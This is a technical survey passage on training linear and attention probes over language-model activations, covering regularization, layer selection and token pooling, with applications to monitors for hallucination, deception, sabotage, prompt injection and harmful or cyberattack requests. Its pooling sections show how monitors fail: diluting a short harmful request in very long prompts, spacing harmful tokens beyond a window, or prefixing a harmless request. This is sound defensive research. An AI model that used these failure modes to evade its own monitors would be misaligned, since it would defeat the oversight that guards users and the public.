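As the penalty approaches zero, the probe's direction depends on how much data there is. If the data are separable, the probe finds the widest-margin direction, as *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification* (2025) explains. With unlimited Gaussian data whose classes share a covariance Σ, it finds the whitened direction Σ⁻¹δ.

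In that Gaussian case, one formula covers the whole range. Integrating the second condition by parts shows that w points along (Σ + κI)⁻¹δ, where I is the identity matrix and κ goes from zero to infinity as the penalty does. Whitening divides δ's component along each principal direction by the variance v in that direction. The penalized probe divides by v + κ instead, so it leaves directions with variance well below κ almost unwhitened. For the two-number example from the previous section, with a correlation of 0.9 in training, the results are:

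| κ | Direction | AUROC, correlation 0.9 | AUROC, correlation −0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, −0.90) | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| 1 | (1, −0.45) | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| 9 | (1, −0.09) | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| ∞ | (1, 0) | 0.76 | 0.76 |

A validation set with the same correlation as the training data favours the top row, while one with the correlation reversed favours the bottom row. Sweeping λ therefore also chooses between the estimators of the previous section, and the choice depends on the validation data.

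### L1, early stopping and principal components

An L1 penalty replaces the squared length with λ times the sum of the weights' absolute values, which sets many weights to exactly zero. When all weights are zero, the gradient of the unpenalized loss with respect to weight j has magnitude np(1 − p)|δⱼ|, and the weight stays at zero unless this exceeds λ. As λ falls from a high value, the weight for the number whose class averages differ most becomes nonzero first. *Regularized Linear Regression for Binary Classification* (2023) finds that with squared loss, too, a strong L1 penalty keeps only the largest entries of the difference of means.

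L1 regularization suits cases where a few of the probe's inputs encode the concept. In a raw activation, a concept's direction may be spread over thousands of numbers. L2 is the more natural default for raw activations because its solution, unlike L1's, wouldn't change if the axes were rotated.

Early stopping, which Alain and Bengio used, keeps the weights small by limiting training time. If gradient descent starts from zero on balanced classes, its first step is (η/4)·δ, where η is the step size, so a probe stopped after one step is a difference-of-means probe. On separable data, further steps turn the probe towards the direction with the widest margin. Wu and colleagues prove that after t sufficiently small steps, the weights are within 45° of the L2 solution with λ = n/(ηt) and between 0.59 and 3.42 times as long. This guarantee is loose for intermediate values of t, although the angle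 goes to zero as training continues on separable data.

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which the activations vary most, and a probe can fit an unpenalized logistic regression on only the top k. L2 gradually shrinks the weights along low-variance directions, whereas PCA removes those directions completely, which is a mistake if the concept depends on them. In the two-number example with balanced classes, the top component is roughly (1, 0.87), and a probe confined to it has an AUROC of 0.65, compared with 0.92 for a probe that uses only the discarded component.

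### Fitting a probe in practice

1. **Standardize the features.** Subtract each number's training-set mean and divide by its training-set standard deviation s, then apply the same values to the validation and test sets. Without this step, numbers with a large spread need only small weights and largely escape the penalty. Standardizing also changes the strong-penalty limit. In the original coordinates it becomes δⱼ/sⱼ², which corrects for each number's variance but not for correlations.
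2. **Sweep the penalty.** Try values of λ spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale over several orders of magnitude, and keep the one with the best validation score. *World Properties without World Models* (2026), which predicts places and dates by penalized linear regression, tries 20 values from 0.01 to 1,000, and extends the range to 100,000 for transformer activations. If the best value lies at the edge of the range, widen it. For a detector, the validation score should be the measure that matters in use, such as recall at 1% false positives.
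3. **Weight the classes if they are unbalanced.** The standard scheme multiplies each example's loss so that both classes count equally in total. This moves the threshold a good deal but may barely turn the direction, since neither the difference of means nor the widest-margin direction depends on the weights. It does change how strong a given λ is, because np(1 − p) becomes n/4 in the formula above. With 1,000 examples and 1% positives, that is a rise from 9.9 to 250, so the sweep has to come after the weighting.
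4. **Run the solver until it converges.** L-BFGS, a common choice, estimates the curvature of the loss from recent gradients and sets its own step lengths. With an L2 penalty the best w is unique, so two runs from different starting points must agree. If they don't, at least one stopped too soon.
5. **Refit on the training and validation sets together.** Keep λ fixed if the loss is a sum. If it is an average, reduce λ in proportion to the larger number of examples.

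Researchers often use a default regularization strength instead of sweeping over several values. Hastie, Rosset and colleagues observed in *The Entire Regularization Path for the Support Vector Machine* (2004) that users of that related classifier commonly kept a default penalty, often the least restrictive one, although the choice could be critical. *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) standardizes its features but keeps an L1 penalty at C = 1, scikit-learn's default strength.

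Fixing the penalty is easier to defend when the aim is to compare layers. *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) uses 8,192 features and far fewer examples, so it sets C to 0.01 in advance to keep the probes from simply separating the training data. Because the penalty was not tuned to the layer results, the choice of penalty could not have influenced them through selection. However, one penalty may suit some layers better than others.

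### How much tuning changes results

Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RAPTOR*, isolated the effect of the penalty. They fitted L2-penalized logistic regression to last-token activations from every layer of six models, on six datasets that include factual statements, film-review sentiment, hate speech and sarcasm. They compared tuning λ for each layer on validation data with keeping λ = 1 (equivalent to C = 1).

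Tuning raised accuracy by 3.52 percentage points on average across layers, and by 3.08 points at the layer with the best validation accuracy. Most of the gain came from the harder tasks. On Llama-3.1-70B at the best layer, hate-speech accuracy rose from 72.6% to 79.0%, while accuracy on statements about cities stayed at 99.9%.

Tuning also made the directions more stable, which matters for steering. Gao and colleagues refitted each probe 20 times, each time leaving out a random fifth of the training and validation examples, and measured the cosine similarity between the resulting directions. The median similarity over 18 combinations of model and dataset was 0.90 with tuning and 0.81 without. Difference of means was even more stable on average, but the tuned probe was 3.96 points more accurate at the best layer.

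The same experiment shows how an untuned baseline can reverse a conclusion. It included two more elaborate methods, the nonlinear xRFM and GCS, which models a concept as a distribution over many directions.

| Method | Accuracy at the best layer | Gain over the fixed penalty | Gain over the tuned penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| xRFM | 86.37% | +2.81 | −0.28 |
| GCS | 84.89% | +1.33 | −1.75 |

A paper that compared either method only with the default logistic regression would have reported an improvement.

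The choice of solver can produce the same illusion. In a blog post on attention probes, EleutherAI compared solvers for probes on mean-pooled activations from two small Gemma models. Most probes did at least as well with L-BFGS as with AdamW, the usual optimizer for neural networks, though the post shows this in a plot without giving an average gain. Attention probes with eight heads beat every mean probe trained with AdamW, but only most of those trained with L-BFGS.

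AdamW can stop far from the solution, and it also approaches a different solution than gradient descent does. Adam, on which AdamW is based, rescales the gradient separately for each weight, so its first step moves every weight by the same amount, whatever the size of δⱼ. On separable data, gradient descent tends to the direction with the widest margin for a given length of w. Adam tends to the direction with the widest margin for a given largest weight, according to work that *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) reviews. Probes trained with the two methods can therefore both fit the training data perfectly but rank new examples differently. Nobody has shown that this explains EleutherAI's result.

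The largest gap between two linear probes comes from an appendix by Kramár and colleagues, who tested their probe designs on Google's open Gemma-2 9B model. They trained a linear probe with the same settings as their attention probes. For comparison they also took logistic-regression results from Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, who had chosen among ten penalty strengths on validation data. These are AUROCs, with the median over 100 random seeds for the two probes that Kramár and colleagues trained:

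| Dataset | Linear probe, attention-probe settings | Tuned logistic regression | Best attention probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short descriptions | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Virtue ethics | 0.67 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Deontology | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Justice | 0.74 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Commonsense morality | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| News: technology | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| News: politics | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
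| News: entertainment | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Median | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

The attention probe's lead over the linear probe is 0.17 at the median, but its lead over tuned logistic regression is only 0.03.

Tuning may not explain the whole difference between the two linear probes, because they also used different tokens. Kramár and colleagues averaged activations over the whole text, while Kantamneni and colleagues used only the last token's activation. Averaging suits news topics, since words throughout an article indicate its topic, and on that task the poorly tuned probe did about as well as the tuned one. A moral judgement may depend on how the parts of a text fit together, which the last token's activation can reflect better than an average.

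Kramár and colleagues blame their training settings, and two details support this explanation. They generally trained for 1,000 steps of AdamW with a learning rate of 0.0001 and a weight decay of 0.003. AdamW's weight decay shrinks the weights at each step by the product of those two numbers, which adds up to only about 0.03% over the whole run, practically no penalty. The linear probe's results also varied with the random seed more than those of any other design, with the best seed 0.014 above the median. A penalized logistic regression that had converged would have given the same answer for every seed.

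Kramár and colleagues therefore used the tuned results as the linear reference in their charts. Elsewhere in the appendices, however, they compared the best attention probe with the poorly tuned linear one and estimated that a better design improves AUROC by 0.109, roughly ten times the gain from picking a good seed. Their main tests on cyber-misuse also use linear probes from their own training setup as baselines, so poor tuning may also explain part of the new designs' advantage there.

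## Choosing one layer or combining several

A penalty and a good solver improve a probe trained on one layer's activations, but they don't determine which layer to use. Alain and Bengio trained a probe at every layer to compare the layers. A detector has to return one score, so its designer must either choose one layer or combine several.

### Why the best layer is often in the middle

The last layer was the obvious choice to probe in the image classifiers of 2016. On ResNet-50, Alain and Bengio found that probe error fell at each successive block except one, where it rose from 0.76 to 0.77.

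In language models, the peak tends to come earlier. Whether an answer is false or a request is dangerous depends on many tokens, and the model needs several layers to combine them, so the early layers contain too little information about the property. Each later layer adds its output to a running total, called the residual stream, so that information seldom disappears. But the last layers add a lot of detail about which word comes next, which is mostly noise to a linear probe trained on limited examples. This explanation fits the measurements, but it was proposed after they were made.

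Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, trained L2-penalized logistic regressions to separate factual from hallucinated answers. They used three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and three datasets of ready-made answers, and read the last token. The best layer was between 12 and 14 in Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, and was layer 18 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B. These are their average AUROCs over the nine combinations of model and dataset:

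| Layer | AUROC |
|---|---|
| A quarter of the way through | 0.910 |
| Halfway | 0.941 |
| Three quarters of the way through | 0.934 |
| Last | 0.918 |
| Best for each model and dataset | 0.952 |

The best layer to probe depends on the property. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026), probes for harmful behaviour do best around layers 32 to 48 and slightly worse in the last layers. Probes for how the model assesses itself score above 0.9 from layer 8 onwards, so the choice among those layers hardly matters.

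Layers near the middle are a common choice. McKenzie and colleagues used layer 31 of 80, Kantamneni and colleagues used layer 20 of the 42 in Gemma-2 9B, and Kramár and colleagues used the layer exactly halfway through Gemini. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, used a later layer, at 80% of the model's depth, for probes on trivia, unsafe replies and mathematics.

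### Choosing the layer without the test set

Trying every layer on the test set and reporting the best result makes a probe look better than it is. Suppose a model has 32 layers and the probe on each has a true AUROC of 0.90. With 100 positive and 100 negative test examples, each measured AUROC has a standard error of about 0.021. The highest of 32 independent measurements would average about 0.944, which is about two standard errors too high.

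Every probe scores the same texts, so errors at different layers are correlated. If the correlation is 0.9, the excess is multiplied by √(1 − 0.9), or about 0.32, and the best layer appears to score 0.914. The remaining spurious gain of 0.014 is as large as many of the differences between competing probe designs.

Choosing the layer on validation data avoids this inflation, but the best layer's result is still useful as an upper estimate of performance. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports probe results from whichever layer had the highest mean AUROC over three random seeds. Someone building a detector would probably get a slightly lower score.

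### Weighted sums and averaged scores

Most ways of combining layers produce a score of the form

Σ w_ℓ·h_ℓ + b,

where h_ℓ is the activation at layer ℓ and w_ℓ is the direction the probe uses there. They differ in how they find the directions.

The oldest method of combining layers in language research is a learned weighted sum, h = γ Σ s_ℓh_ℓ, where the weights s_ℓ are positive and add to 1, and γ sets the overall scale. ELMo, a 2018 system for representing words in context, used this sum to combine a language model's layers for other tasks. Edge probing, a set of grammatical and semantic tests from 2019, used it for probes. A linear probe w on the sum applies the weight vector w_ℓ = γs_ℓw to each layer ℓ, so it uses the same direction at every layer and varies only the strength. The sum adds only one number per layer, but it works poorly for a property that the model encodes along different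 directions at different layers.

Averaging the scores of K separately trained probes allows each layer its own direction:

score = (1/K) Σ (w_ℓ·h_ℓ + b_ℓ).

How much this helps depends on whether the probes make the same mistakes. Scale each layer's score so that it has a variance of 1 within each class, and let d′ be the distance between the two class averages. For Gaussian scores, AUROC = Φ(d′/√2). Suppose every layer has the same d′, and any two layers' scores have a correlation of ρ within each class. Averaging leaves the distance between the class averages unchanged but reduces the variance to (1 + (K − 1)ρ)/K. The separation of the averaged score is therefore

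d′_avg = d′ · √(K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)).

Take six layers with d′ = 2:

1. One layer alone has an AUROC of Φ(2/√2) = Φ(1.41) = 0.92.
2. At ρ = 0.8, d′_avg = 2√(6/5) = 2.19, and AUROC = Φ(1.55) = 0.94.
3. At ρ = 0.2, d′_avg = 2√(6/2) = 3.46, and AUROC = Φ(2.45) = 0.99.

The same assumptions give recall at 1% false positives, which is Φ(d′ − 2.33):

| Scores averaged | Correlation | AUROC | Recall at 1% false positives |
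|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | – | 0.92 | 37% |
| Six layers | 0.8 | 0.94 | 45% |
| Unlimited layers | 0.8 | 0.94 | 46% |
| Six layers | 0.2 | 0.99 | 87% |

At a correlation of 0.8, combining six layers gives nearly all the benefit that combining more layers could give. The 0.02 improvement in AUROC means that a strict detector catches 45% of positives instead of 37%.

Neighbouring layers tend to have highly correlated scores because their activations share most of the residual stream. Errors from more distant layers may be less correlated, but those layers often perform worse. If three of the six layers have d′ = 2 and the other three have d′ = 1, averaging all six scores with a correlation of ρ = 0.8 gives an AUROC of 0.88, which is lower than that of a single layer with d′ = 2.

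Lee and colleagues built a method called LayerMix that leaves out the weak layers:

1. Score every layer by five-fold cross-validation on the training data, using logistic regression with a strong L2 penalty.
2. Keep the five layers with the highest AUROC.
3. Retrain a probe on each of those layers with all the training data, and average the five predicted probabilities.

The chosen layers were usually consecutive. LayerMix averaged 0.954 over the nine combinations, compared with 0.944 for an average of all layers and 0.952 for the best single layer. Keeping three, seven or ten layers instead of five changed the result by at most 0.002. If the five layers were equally good, the formula would imply a correlation of about 0.97 between them, given the gain over the best layer. The real correlation is probably lower, since the other four layers were slightly worse than the best.

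*Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of sabotage detection, uses a looser filter. It trains probes on six layers between 30% and 90% of the model's depth and averages those with a training loss below 0.6. Guessing 50% every time gives a loss of 0.69, so the filter removes probes that learned almost nothing. Unlike cross-validation, it cannot catch a probe that has memorized its training examples. The study also tries a small transformer that processes layers and tokens together.

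### One probe on many layers

A third option is to concatenate the layers' activations and fit one linear probe, training all the directions w_ℓ together. Such a probe can represent any weighted sum of layers and any average of linear scores. It can also use one layer to cancel noise in another. Suppose two layers have d′ = 2 and d′ = 1, and their scores correlate at 0.8. Averaging the scores lowers AUROC from the better layer's 0.92 to 0.87. Subtracting half the weaker score from the stronger one raises it to 0.94, because the weaker layer shares more of the stronger layer's noise than of its signal.

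Joining layers lengthens the probe's weight vector, which makes it much easier to overfit a small training set. Joining all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B, for example, gives 131,072 numbers per token. In the experiments of Lee and colleagues, a probe on three joined layers averaged 0.870, while a probe on just the middle layer, one of those three, scored 0.941. The joined probe could have matched that score with zero weights on the other two layers, so the problem was in the fitting. Lee and colleagues gave it the same fixed penalty as the single-layer probes, and tuning the penalty separately might have improved its score.

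*Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) reports a smaller drop in performance from combining layers. Its probes detect whether a model has read hostile instructions hidden in outside material. Joining three adjacent layers lowered the AUROC, averaged over four positions in the model, from 0.964 to 0.956, though the best results were almost equal, at 0.971 and 0.972. Again, both designs used the same training settings. Bakker and Louizos found that a linear probe on all layers did about as well as one on the layer 80% of the way through the model.

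Bakker and Louizos had another reason to join the layers. A probe's weights normally fit only one model, because models differ in depth and in the length of their activations. They joined all the layers into one vector g and replaced it with its angles to the vectors g_j of a fixed set of 300 or 600 reference examples:

r_j = arccos(g·g_j / (‖g‖‖g_j‖)).

Every model then yields the same number of features, in the same order. A linear probe on these angles scored 81.8% AUROC at predicting whether a model would solve a mathematics problem, against 77.9% for an ordinary probe at 80% depth. On unsafe replies it was slightly worse, at 94.9% against 96.5% on one dataset and 87.5% against 88.6% on the other. When moved to another model without retraining, the probe kept, on average, at least 85% of its AUROC above chance. The method joins the activations without rescaling them, so layers with longer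 activation vectors influence the angles more.

### The probe in Constitutional Classifiers++

The strongest published result for reading every layer is in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), in which Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic trained a linear probe on the joined activations of all layers of Claude Sonnet 4. The probe is meant to stop people extracting information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It scores the conversation at every token so that it can interrupt a reply.

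The training labels describe whole conversations, but the probe must judge conversations before they end. Two conversations may begin with the same harmless question before one turns dangerous. Ordinary cross-entropy trains the probe to classify the shared opening as harmful in one case and harmless in the other, which pushes its predicted probability of harm there towards 50%.

Cunningham and colleagues therefore weighted the loss at each token by the probe's own score. Let z_t be the score at token t, smoothed by averaging over 16 tokens, and let y be the conversation's label. The loss is

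Σ a_t · CE(y, σ(z_t)), with a_t = exp(z_t/τ) / Σ_u exp(z_u/τ),

where CE is cross-entropy, σ turns a score into a probability and the temperature τ was 1. Tokens with low scores barely count. If 100 opening tokens score −4 and the next 10 score 3, the opening makes up 91% of the tokens but receives 0.9% of the weight. In a harmless conversation, a few high scores dominate the loss instead, so the training strongly penalizes the false alarms that would wrongly cut off a reply.

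The all-layer probe was tested on about 7,000 exchanges from people paid to break the safeguards, none of whom had contributed training data. With the threshold set to flag 0.1% of ordinary conversations, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded. Probes on fewer layers did consistently worse. Training without the weighted loss or without smoothing also let more attacks through, and leaving out both was worst. The all-layer probe beat a separate small language-model classifier and nearly matched one built from Claude Haiku 4.5.

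Reading every layer adds little computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate about 377,000 operations per token for an all-layer probe on a model with 27 billion parameters, compared with 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier. Storage is a bigger obstacle during training. In Llama-3.3-70B, the activations of all layers total 655,360 numbers per token, or 1.3 megabytes at two bytes each. Cunningham and colleagues found it faster to recompute activations than to save and reload them.

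In a trial on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to a larger classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. Kramár and colleagues did not compare against all-layer probes, which they list as a limitation.

### Attention across layers

The directions and weights so far are the same for every text. An attention mechanism can instead give more weight to layer 12 for one answer and to layer 20 for another. Suresh, Aljundi and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection*, built such a probe, called CLAP:

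1. Take the activation of the answer's last token at every layer.
2. Multiply each activation by a learned matrix P to shorten it to 128 numbers, x_ℓ = Ph_ℓ.
3. Treat the results as a sequence and put a learned vector at the front.
4. Run the sequence through one or two small transformer layers, and apply a linear classifier to the output at the front position.

Inside each transformer layer, the front position receives a sum Σ α_ℓVx_ℓ, where V is a learned matrix. The weights are α_ℓ ∝ exp(q·Kx_ℓ/√m), where q is a vector of length m computed from the front position and K is another learned matrix. The front position itself also has a weight. This resembles ELMo's weighted sum, except that the weights depend on the text. The complete probe is nonlinear and has about a million parameters.

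CLAP's average AUROC was 0.1 to 2.5 percentage points higher than that of a linear probe on the last layer, a weak baseline, on answers from five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Suresh and colleagues also compared CLAP with a simpler probe that shortens the activations in the same way, joins them and applies a linear classifier. On Llama-7B, the simpler probe was slightly better on data like its training data, scoring 82.7% against 82.0% on one set of questions and 87.0% against 86.6% on another. CLAP was slightly better on a different kind of question, but both probes scored below 58%, not far above chance.

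Lee and colleagues ran CLAP's published code on their own activations and got an average of 0.928, compared with 0.941 for a logistic regression on the middle layer. They trained CLAP with three-fold cross-validation and the logistic regressions with five-fold, so CLAP had less training data, which may account for part of the gap.

### How much combining adds when the best layer is known

In Lee and colleagues' experiments, most of the benefit of combining layers came from avoiding a bad one. LayerMix beat the last layer by 0.036, and the best single layer beat the last layer by 0.034. LayerMix beat the middle layer by 0.013, enough to cut false positives by 15 to 20% at a recall of 90%. It beat the best single layer by 0.002, a difference that was statistically significant in six of the nine combinations.

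A fairer comparison would use one layer chosen by cross-validation on the training data. Lee and colleagues don't report this separately, since their entry for a LayerMix of one layer repeats the best layer's results. Choosing a layer close to the best one would probably lower the score only slightly. On Qwen2.5-7B and the TruthfulQA questions, five neighbouring layers all scored above 0.93, and the best scored 0.943.

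Choosing the best layer is harder under distribution shift, because the layer that does best in validation may do worse on new data. Suresh and colleagues tested this with twenty pairs of datasets, training probes on one dataset in each pair and testing them on the other. Averaged over the five models, CLAP's relative gain in AUROC was 3.9% over the last layer but only 1.4% over the layer that had done best in validation. On Llama-3.1-8B, CLAP did 1.6% worse than that layer. Combining layers therefore gives modest protection against choosing a poor layer, and other choices can matter far more. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) found that, across 2,000 deception probes, the wording of the system prompt explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, much more than the choice of layer did.

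The Anthropic result is harder to attribute to a badly chosen layer, since every reduction in the number of layers made the probe worse. The probe's training set was large enough that a quarter of it worked as well as more, which reduces the risk of overfitting a long weight vector. The threshold was also set at 0.1% false positives rather than 1%, and small improvements in separation matter more at the stricter threshold. Attacks that disguise a request may affect some layers more than others, which would make the layers' errors less correlated, but nobody has published a measurement of this.

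For a detector trained on a few thousand examples, the evidence favours a single layer chosen by validation, or an average over that layer and its neighbours if the software can read them with little overhead. Concatenating all layers makes more sense with a large training set and a very low tolerance for false alarms, if the penalty is retuned for the longer vector.

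## Pooling across tokens, from averaging to attention

After choosing a layer, a designer must also decide how to pool the activations of all S tokens in a text into one score. The pooling rule determines which texts a probe can detect, because a dangerous request may fill a whole prompt or take up ten tokens in a hundred thousand.

A probe that reads only the last token can miss information. That token's activation can draw on everything before it, but the model compresses and filters what it carries forward. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), which probes language models that make forecasts, gives this as a reason to pool, since the tokens together hold information that each one alone has lost.

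### The rules

Let x_t be the activation at token t, and z_t = w·x_t + b the linear probe's score there.

| Rule | Score of the whole text |
|---|---|
| Last token | z_S |
| Mean | (1/S) Σ z_t |
| Maximum | max_t z_t |
| Softmax | Σ a_t z_t, with a_t = exp(z_t/φ) / Σ_u exp(z_u/φ) |
| Exponential moving average | max_t e_t, with e_t = αz_t + (1 − α)e_{t−1} and e_0 = 0 |
| Maximum of rolling means | max_t (z_t + … + z_{t+T−1})/T |
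| Attention, one head | Σ a_t(v·x_t), with a_t = exp(q·x_t) / Σ_u exp(q·x_u) |
| Attention, several heads | The sum of the one-head scores, with a separate q and v for each head |
| MultiMax | Σ_h max_t (v_h·x_t), with one direction v_h for each head h |
| Rolling attention | The highest one-head attention score over any T tokens in a row |
| Covariance | Σ_ij W_ij M_ij, with M = (1/S) Σ (Lᵀx_t)(Rᵀx_t)ᵀ |

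The softmax rule weights tokens by their own scores. A large φ brings the pooled score close to the mean, and a φ near zero brings it close to the maximum. An attention probe learns two directions instead of one. The query q determines each token's weight, and the value v determines what the token contributes, so a token can have a high score but receive little weight.

One-head attention includes several simpler rules as special cases. Setting q to zero gives the mean, and setting q to v/φ gives the softmax rule. EleutherAI also adds a learned multiple of the token's position to q·x_t, and a very large multiple puts all the weight on the last token. So when an attention probe does worse than one of these rules, the cause is poor fitting or too little data, as with the probes on joined layers.

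Most of these rules are recent additions to probing. Kantamneni and colleagues introduced one-head attention in 2025, and EleutherAI extended it to several heads. McKenzie and colleagues added the softmax rule and rolling means. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues proposed the moving average, which needs no training of its own because they applied it to a probe already trained with the mean rule. Kramár and colleagues added MultiMax and rolling attention, which both use a small neural network to transform each activation before pooling.

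Attention inside a language model compares every token with every earlier one, so its cost grows with the square of the length. An attention probe has a fixed query, which makes it much cheaper. Kramár and colleagues show that each head only has to keep its current average A and the sum Z of its unnormalized weights. When a new token arrives with logit s = q·x and value v·x, the update is

Z ← Z + eˢ, then A ← A + (eˢ/Z)(v·x − A).

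In practice, the software stores log Z because Z can overflow. Each token takes a constant amount of computation, and its activation can be discarded afterward. On Llama-3.3-70B, McKenzie and colleagues estimate about 16,000 operations per token for an attention probe and 8,000 for a mean probe.

### A short request in a long text

Suppose ten consecutive harmful tokens score +8, every other token scores −1, and the detector flags a text whose pooled score is above zero.

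1. In a text of 1,000 tokens, the mean is (10·8 − 990)/1,000 = −0.91, a miss.
2. Let an attention probe give harmful tokens a logit of 5 and the others 0. Each harmful token then has e⁵ = 148 times the weight of another token. The score is (1,484·8 − 990)/(1,484 + 990) = 4.4, a catch.
3. In a text of 100,000 tokens, the same attention probe scores (1,484·8 − 99,990)/(1,484 + 99,990) = −0.87, a miss.
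4. A rolling mean with a width of 10 scores 8 on both texts.
5. Now take a harmless text with one stray token at +8. The maximum is 8, a false alarm, but the best rolling mean is (8 − 9)/10 = −0.1, so the text passes.

With attention, the signal is still diluted, but at longer text lengths than with averaging. The probe detects the ten tokens only if their attention logit exceeds that of the other tokens by a gap g such that 80·e^g > S − 10, where S is the number of tokens in the text. This requires a gap of about 2.5 for 1,000 tokens, 7.1 for 100,000 and 9.4 for a million. A gap of 3 is enough to classify short training texts, so training on them may not produce a gap of 9.

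The maximum has the opposite problem of raising more false alarms as texts get longer. If one harmless token in 100,000 gets a stray high score, the maximum raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless 1,000-token texts and 63% of harmless 100,000-token texts. A moving average with α = 0.5 is not much safer, because half its weight falls on the newest token, so the stray token lifts it from −1 to 3.5.

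A rolling mean needs a suitable window width. A window of 40 still detects the ten tokens, scoring 1.25, but a window of 100 scores −0.1. Someone could also defeat the window of 10 by spacing the harmful tokens more than ten apart. Rolling attention also loses some of the protection against stray tokens. If the stray token has a logit of 5, its window scores 7.5, so the probe has to learn a query that gives such tokens little weight.

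### High-stakes conversations

Averaging has difficulty when a property shows in only ten isolated tokens, but it does well for the many properties that show throughout a text. McKenzie and colleagues tested six pooling rules on one such property, the stakes of a conversation.

The researchers built about 8,000 training examples in steps. GPT-4o first described pairs of situations, one with high stakes and one with low, and then wrote a message for each. The messages varied in length, tone and style, and were in English, French, German and Hindi. The researchers discarded examples whose stakes were ambiguous or that a simple word-counting classifier could label from giveaways such as "minor" or "trivial". They trained each probe three times on the same layer of Llama-3.3-70B, with φ = 5 for the softmax rule and a width of 40 for rolling means.

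On outside datasets, the attention, softmax and mean probes performed best, with only small differences between them. Attention did best on the development data, with an average AUROC above 0.95, and softmax did best on the test data. The last-token probe did poorly throughout. The maximum and rolling-mean probes nearly matched the best ones on a set of medical dialogues but not elsewhere. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the stakes usually depend on the whole conversation, but that a few specific words may determine them in the medical dialogues.

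Their hand-written tests show where learned weights can go wrong. In a message that mentioned a jammer, the value direction gave "jammer" a high score, but most of the attention went to "research" and "purposes", and the probe classified the message as low-stakes. Putting a request for a three-day Barcelona itinerary before a request for ways to harass people on the streets also lowered the score, much as in the dilution example.

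The mean probe did best with few training examples. Attention has twice as many weights to fit, but that can't fully explain the result, because softmax also needed more data and has no more weights than the mean. Softmax and attention both concentrate on fewer tokens in each text, which may make what they learn from a small sample noisier.

Adding examples from the target datasets improved the probes more than choosing among the three best rules did. As few as 32 examples raised AUROC noticeably. With more, the probes outperformed a prompted Llama-3.3-70B, the strongest of the language-model monitors. The synthetic examples still helped when the researchers added 256 target examples.

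### One head or eight

EleutherAI compared rules on many more tasks, using two families of datasets. The first, MOSAIC, includes news topics, customer requests, product reviews and jailbreak attempts (prompts written to get around a model's safety training). The second comes from *Neurons in a Haystack*, a 2023 study of what individual neurons respond to.

Mean probes usually beat last-token probes on the MOSAIC family, but the reverse was usually true on the other family. This may explain why last-token probes can do so badly on high-stakes conversations but reach AUROCs around 0.95 in Lee and colleagues' work on hallucinated answers.

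On MOSAIC, attention with one head gave mixed results against mean pooling, while eight heads usually did better. Going from one head to two helped about as much as going from two to eight. On the *Haystack* datasets, even one head beat mean pooling, but eight heads were not clearly better than using only the last token. Attention with a position term can reproduce the last-token rule, but adding heads evidently didn't make that solution easy to find.

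The heads also spread their attention more widely as their number grew. Some attention patterns were easy to interpret. On short biographies, for example, the single-head probe attended to words that indicate gender. EleutherAI concludes that attention mostly performs about as well as the better of the mean and the last token on each dataset. Attention is still useful when it isn't known in advance which of the two will work.

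### Cyberattack requests in very long prompts

The largest differences between rules come from Kramár and colleagues' work on requests for help with cyberattacks. They probed Gemini 2.5 Flash, which accepts prompts of up to about a million tokens. The training set had 3,175 examples and no very long prompts. To make long test prompts, they combined code from public repositories with a request, which they placed at the start, at the end or just before the last repository. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

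Their test error is a weighted average of nine error rates. False alarms on ordinary traffic have the largest weight, 50, and those on harmless questions about security have a weight of 2. The paper gives missed attacks a weight of 5, but its published test errors match a weight of 2. The mean, attention and rolling attention probes rank in the same order with either weight.

| Probe | Test error | Missed short attacks | Missed long attacks | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
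|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 6.18% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Linear, moving average | 8.63% | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention | 3.53% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| MultiMax | 5.35% | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Rolling attention | 2.64% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |

The results on long prompts are much like the worked example. Averaging dilutes the request so much that the mean probe misses almost every attack, and attention does only slightly better. Rules that take a maximum over single tokens catch nearly every long attack but raise many false alarms. A window of ten tokens avoids most errors of both kinds. Kramár and colleagues say in one passage that plain attention fails on long prompts by raising false alarms, but in their results it raises none and misses 88% of attacks.

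Not all of the improvement over the linear mean probe comes from pooling. The attention probes pass each activation through two hidden layers of width 100 before they pool, and the linear probe ran with settings chosen for larger probes. Two other comparisons better isolate the effect of the pooling rule. Attention and rolling attention both have the hidden layers, so the drop in missed long attacks from 88% with attention to 3% with rolling attention is mainly due to the window. The two linear probes are trained the same way and differ only in the rule applied afterwards. Switching from the mean to a moving average cut missed long attacks from 99% to 2%, but it also raised false alarms on harmless multi-turn conversations about security from 8% to 75%.

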